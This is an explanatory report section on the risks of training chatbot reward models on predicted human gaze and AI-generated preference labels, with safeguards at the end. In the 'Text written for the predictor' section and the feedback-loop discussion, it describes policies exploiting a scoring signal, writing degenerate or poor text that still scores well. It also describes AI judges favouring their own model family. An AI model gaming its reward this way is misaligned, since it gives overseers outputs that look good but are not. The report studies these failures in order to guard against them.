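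## Risks of training on simulated human signals

Most reward models that use gaze will have to rely on predicted gaze until researchers record the gaze of many more people as they judge responses. No published experiment shows that predicted gaze made a chatbot worse. But research has already shown some of the risks, and developers have longer experience with another simulated signal, AI-generated preference labels.

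### Predictions described as human attention

Galliamov and colleagues conclude in their abstract that human gaze is "a valuable and underused signal", but they used gaze predicted by a model and did not record anyone's eye movements. They explain this in the body of the paper, where they credit the predictions to GECO and ZuCo. Those are collections of recordings, so readers cannot easily tell which model made the predictions.

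In their abstract, Lee and colleagues describe this line of research as "grounding reward learning in human reading behavior" and do not mention that the gaze is synthetic. They say so in later sections, where they also caution that the reward model does not directly estimate human attention.

In the GazeReward paper, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues say that their gaze data is synthetic and compare it to AI feedback. But they also argue that eye tracking, unlike questionnaires or annotation, does not suffer from human biases. That is doubtful even for recorded gaze, which varies with the task and with people's reading habits. A gaze predictor learns those habits from its training data, as the researchers acknowledge in their impact statement.

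Such wording could lead a developer to mistake the predicted gaze in each comparison for a second human signal alongside the label. The predictor computes the gaze from the text, so only the label depends on what the annotator did. The wording has been published, but there is no documented case of a developer making this mistake.

### Readers lost in the average

A predictor trained on many people's reading times produces something close to their average. For example, a response might recommend a dangerous dose of medicine for a dog. Nine pet owners look at the dose for 200 ms each, and a vet who notices the mistake looks at it for 1,100 ms. The average is 290 ms, which gives little sign that anyone noticed the mistake.

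All three research groups that trained gaze-based reward models kept only English examples because the gaze predictors were trained on English text.

Within English, predictions of reading times can carry over fairly well to new groups of readers. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues, 2026) trained a predictor on recordings of 107 native speakers and tested it on 12 native and 12 non-native readers. Predicted and actual reading times correlated at 0.55 for the native readers and 0.59 for the non-native readers.

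The differences appeared in stories that the researchers had deliberately made slow to read. Word length and familiarity fully explained why native readers slowed down, but non-native readers slowed down more than these factors could explain and found the stories much harder. The non-native readers all had advanced English, so beginners might differ more from native readers.

A predictor can also learn the habits of individuals. Deng and colleagues built a version of Eyettention II that reproduces the reading patterns of specific people in its training data. A developer would first have to record each annotator's gaze, and would then learn how that person usually reads but still not know whether they skipped a paragraph this time. No one has tested whether averaging across readers makes reward models less accurate for experts or other groups.

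### Little weight on numbers

GazeDistrib divides a response's score among its tokens according to predicted reading time. Galliamov and colleagues report the average predicted time for each part of speech in OASST2's prompts.

| Part of speech | Average prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Verbs | 0.270 |
| Nouns | 0.230 |
| Adverbs | 0.147 |
| Adjectives | 0.136 |
| Punctuation | 0.132 |
| Numerals | 0.044 |
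| Modal verbs, such as "must" | 0.042 |
| Prepositions and some conjunctions | 0.039 |

Numerals and modal verbs have low values, although changing 7 percent to 70 percent, or "may" to "must", can make a sentence false.

Verbs score six times as high as numerals, but GazeDistrib's softmax changes that ratio when it converts scores to rewards. The new ratio depends on the units of the predictions, which the paper does not specify. The next table applies the formula to "70 percent of homes have trouble", with each word as one token, first using the published averages and then using those averages multiplied by ten.

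| Word | Share with published averages | Share with averages ten times as large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| percent | 17.5% | 20.8% |
| of | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| homes | 17.5% | 20.8% |
| have | 18.3% | 31.1% |
| trouble | 17.5% | 20.8% |

If the reward model recognised the statistic as invented and gave the response a negative score, "70" would receive nearly an equal share of the penalty in the first case and very little in the second. Real predictions also vary within each part of speech, so a long or unusual number might receive a larger share.

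The shares always add up to the full score, so a response with a false number would still get a lower total score than a better one. The more likely harm is that the model would need more training to learn that the number caused the low score. The low weights are established, but Galliamov and colleagues did not check whether their policies made more mistakes with numbers, so this harm has not been shown.

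### Text written for the predictor

Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever scores well, including text that the predictor overrates. The experiment by Säuberli and colleagues shows how this could happen, although they used a predictor to steer a language model's writing rather than to train the model.

A small Llama model wrote short stories. At each step, the predictor estimated how long people would take to read the eight likeliest versions of the text so far. The program then chose between them using the total score

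$$S(y) = \log P(y) + w\,g(y)$$

Here P(y) is the language model's probability for the text y, g(y) is the text's predicted reading time, and w is the gaze weight. A positive w favours text with a longer predicted reading time, and a negative w favours text with a shorter one.

With weights of −2 and +2, the 24 participants' reading times changed in the predicted direction, and the stories remained about as interesting. With weights above +3 or below −3, the text sometimes became highly repetitive. At +5, one story broke down into a single very long hyphenated word.

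Suppose a sentence's score is its log-probability plus its predicted reading time multiplied by a weight. A sensible sentence has a log-probability of −4 and a predicted reading time of 0.5, while a nonsensical one has −12 and 3. The sensible sentence scores higher with a weight of 2 (−3 versus −6), but the nonsensical one scores higher with a weight of 5 (3 versus −1.5).

The same formula would apply to reinforcement learning with predicted reading time as the reward. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy would rank texts by log P(y) + g(y)/β, so a gaze weight of w corresponds to a β of 1/w. The stories began to break down at weights beyond 3, or a β below about 0.33. The β of 0.1 in the earlier DPO example corresponds to a weight of 10. This comparison is rough, because the weight at which stories break down depends on the language model and on the scale of the reading times.

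GazeRM is less exposed to this problem because predicted gaze is only one input to its reward model, which has also learned from preference labels. GazeDistrib is even less exposed because the predictor cannot change the total score. Galliamov and colleagues found no collapse when they graded their policies with a separate reward model, but that model could make the same errors as the first, and they did not ask people to judge the responses. So far, researchers have seen gaze predictors make text break down only when used to steer a model's writing, not when used in reinforcement learning.

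### No person at either end

In Lee and colleagues' experiment on UltraFeedback, GPT-4 produced the labels and a predictor produced the reading times, so the 74.2 percent accuracy measures agreement with GPT-4. People contributed only indirectly, for example through the recordings used to train the predictor.

If GPT-4 fails to flag an invented statistic, the predicted gaze is unlikely to reveal it either. The gaze predictor might even predict a short reading time for the sentence because its words are familiar.

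A feedback loop forms when a policy trained on such scores writes the responses for the next round. Song warns that a policy that has found a shortcut can produce poor responses that score well, which makes later evaluation harder. This risk is hypothetical for synthetic gaze because the published experiments did not repeat the cycle.

*UltraFeedback* (2023) lists its annotator as AI in a table comparing datasets. GPT-4 rated responses separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but a popular version of the data reduces these ratings to one chosen and one rejected response. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness and safety conflict, such a label has to favour one of them. Developers used the UltraFeedback data to train two open chatbots, Zephyr-7B and Tülu 3.

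### What AI labels have shown

AI labels are often good. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several studies in which language models matched or surpassed crowdworkers, mostly at labeling data rather than making complex judgments. Song notes that human annotators often disagree about difficult reasoning and coding tasks, which limits what a reward model can learn from their labels.

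According to Song, AI judges also favour responses from their own model family, longer responses and whichever response comes first. Developers can reduce these biases by using judges from other model families, adjusting for length and reversing the order of the responses.

Errors that a judge shares with the model it is judging are harder to correct. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to 500 difficult prompts, such as changing a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers, once with feedback about the error and once without. The researchers also collected 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained about an answer.

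A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions. The table covers cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the problem.

| Flawed answers | Model that revised them | Judge preferred the corrected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 34% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 54% |

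The judge succeeded in 34 percent of cases. The other 66 percent may include ties, which counted as failures, as well as cases where it preferred the uncorrected answer. The figures for real conversations are less reliable because a model decided which revisions fixed the problem, and its agreement with human checks was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

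Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions. Gemini preferred the corrected answer 87.7 percent of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, and 72.2 percent when it had needed feedback. They conclude that models struggle to judge what they cannot improve. Another explanation is that some errors may be harder for any judge to notice, and testing judges from other model families would help separate the two. Most of the models in Wu's study rejected false claims about which response they had chosen, but being able to reject such claims does not help a judge notice an error it cannot recognise.

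### A scoring error in UltraFeedback

Argilla, a company that makes annotation software, sorted the responses in UltraFeedback by score and read those at the top. Some had the maximum score of 10 but a highly negative critique. The company narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

That is about 3 percent of the dataset's 64,000 prompts, but according to Wu, the correction changed the favoured response in nearly half of all examples. Most of the changes probably occurred because Argilla also switched from the overall score to the separate ratings.

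The critiques made it possible to confirm that the scores were wrong. An error in a predicted reading time would be harder to detect, because the prediction comes without an explanation to check it against.

### Human labels that came from a model

A developer who pays for human labels may receive AI-generated ones. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

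*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond, but some respondents may not have noticed when workers used language models. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimated that 30 to 40 percent of workers use language models to produce text and 34 percent use them to answer open-ended questions.

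These figures cover written answers, not how often annotators ask a model which of two responses to choose. That would be harder to detect, because a click leaves no text to check for a model's writing style. Of the 44 researchers, 28 treated unusually fast work as a warning sign, but a method such as ResponseRank would treat a fast choice as a strong preference.

A recording of gaze or mouse movements could help show whether the annotator read the responses. Synthetic gaze cannot show this, because the predictor produces plausible reading times even if the annotator pasted both responses into a chatbot.

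### The case for simulation

Synthetic gaze is inexpensive and can be generated for every new response, and Deng and colleagues argue that recordings of real readers are not always necessary. Finding the important parts of a text for a summary, for example, does not require data on how one particular person read it.

Simulation also protects privacy. Säuberli and colleagues acknowledge that eye movements can technically be used to identify people. GazeReward's developers did not need to record any annotators, although a predictor that imitates particular people would bring back some of this concern.

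Researchers can also use simulated gaze to estimate how much data a study with real readers would need, as Deng and colleagues show. Errors in the simulation could make the study too small or too large, but its conclusions would still be based on data from people.

### Safeguards

Developers can start by recording where each signal came from. For a label, the record should state whether a person or a model chose it and, if a person did, whether they used AI. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend asking workers which tool they used, what they used it for and how much they relied on it. For synthetic gaze, the record should name the predictor, its version, the recordings it was trained on and the readers' languages.

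With such records, a developer could train a reward model with and without the AI-assisted labels and compare the results. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest the same kind of comparison when researchers exclude suspicious answers, because some of those answers may be genuine.

Developers also need recorded gaze to test their predictors. The OASST-ETC recordings are public and cover 652 responses. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest using them to improve predictors, but recordings used for training can't also serve as an independent test. A developer could split the recordings by prompt and by reader, so that the predictor is tested on texts and people that were not in its training data.

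The test should include a simple baseline, such as word length and frequency. On texts it had not seen, Säuberli and colleagues' predictor explained 35.5 percent of the variation in reading times, while those two features alone explained 31.4 percent. Researchers should also report results separately for numerals, experts and non-native readers, because predictions for any of them can be poor even when the average is good.

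A fixed test set cannot measure how well a predictor handles the new kinds of text that a policy learns to write, so developers should also test the finished policy on people. Säuberli and colleagues' study is a useful example. Each participant read six stories, answered a question about each, and rated its difficulty, naturalness and interest. Participants received ten euros or course credit, so payments totalled at most 240 euros, although the eye tracker is expensive.

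For a chatbot, people could compare responses from policies trained with and without synthetic gaze, without knowing which is which. If the comparisons are independent, about 190 would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true preference of 60 percent for one policy, and about 780 would give the same chance for a preference of 55 percent. Experts should also check the facts, because ordinary readers may prefer a fluent response that contains a false number.
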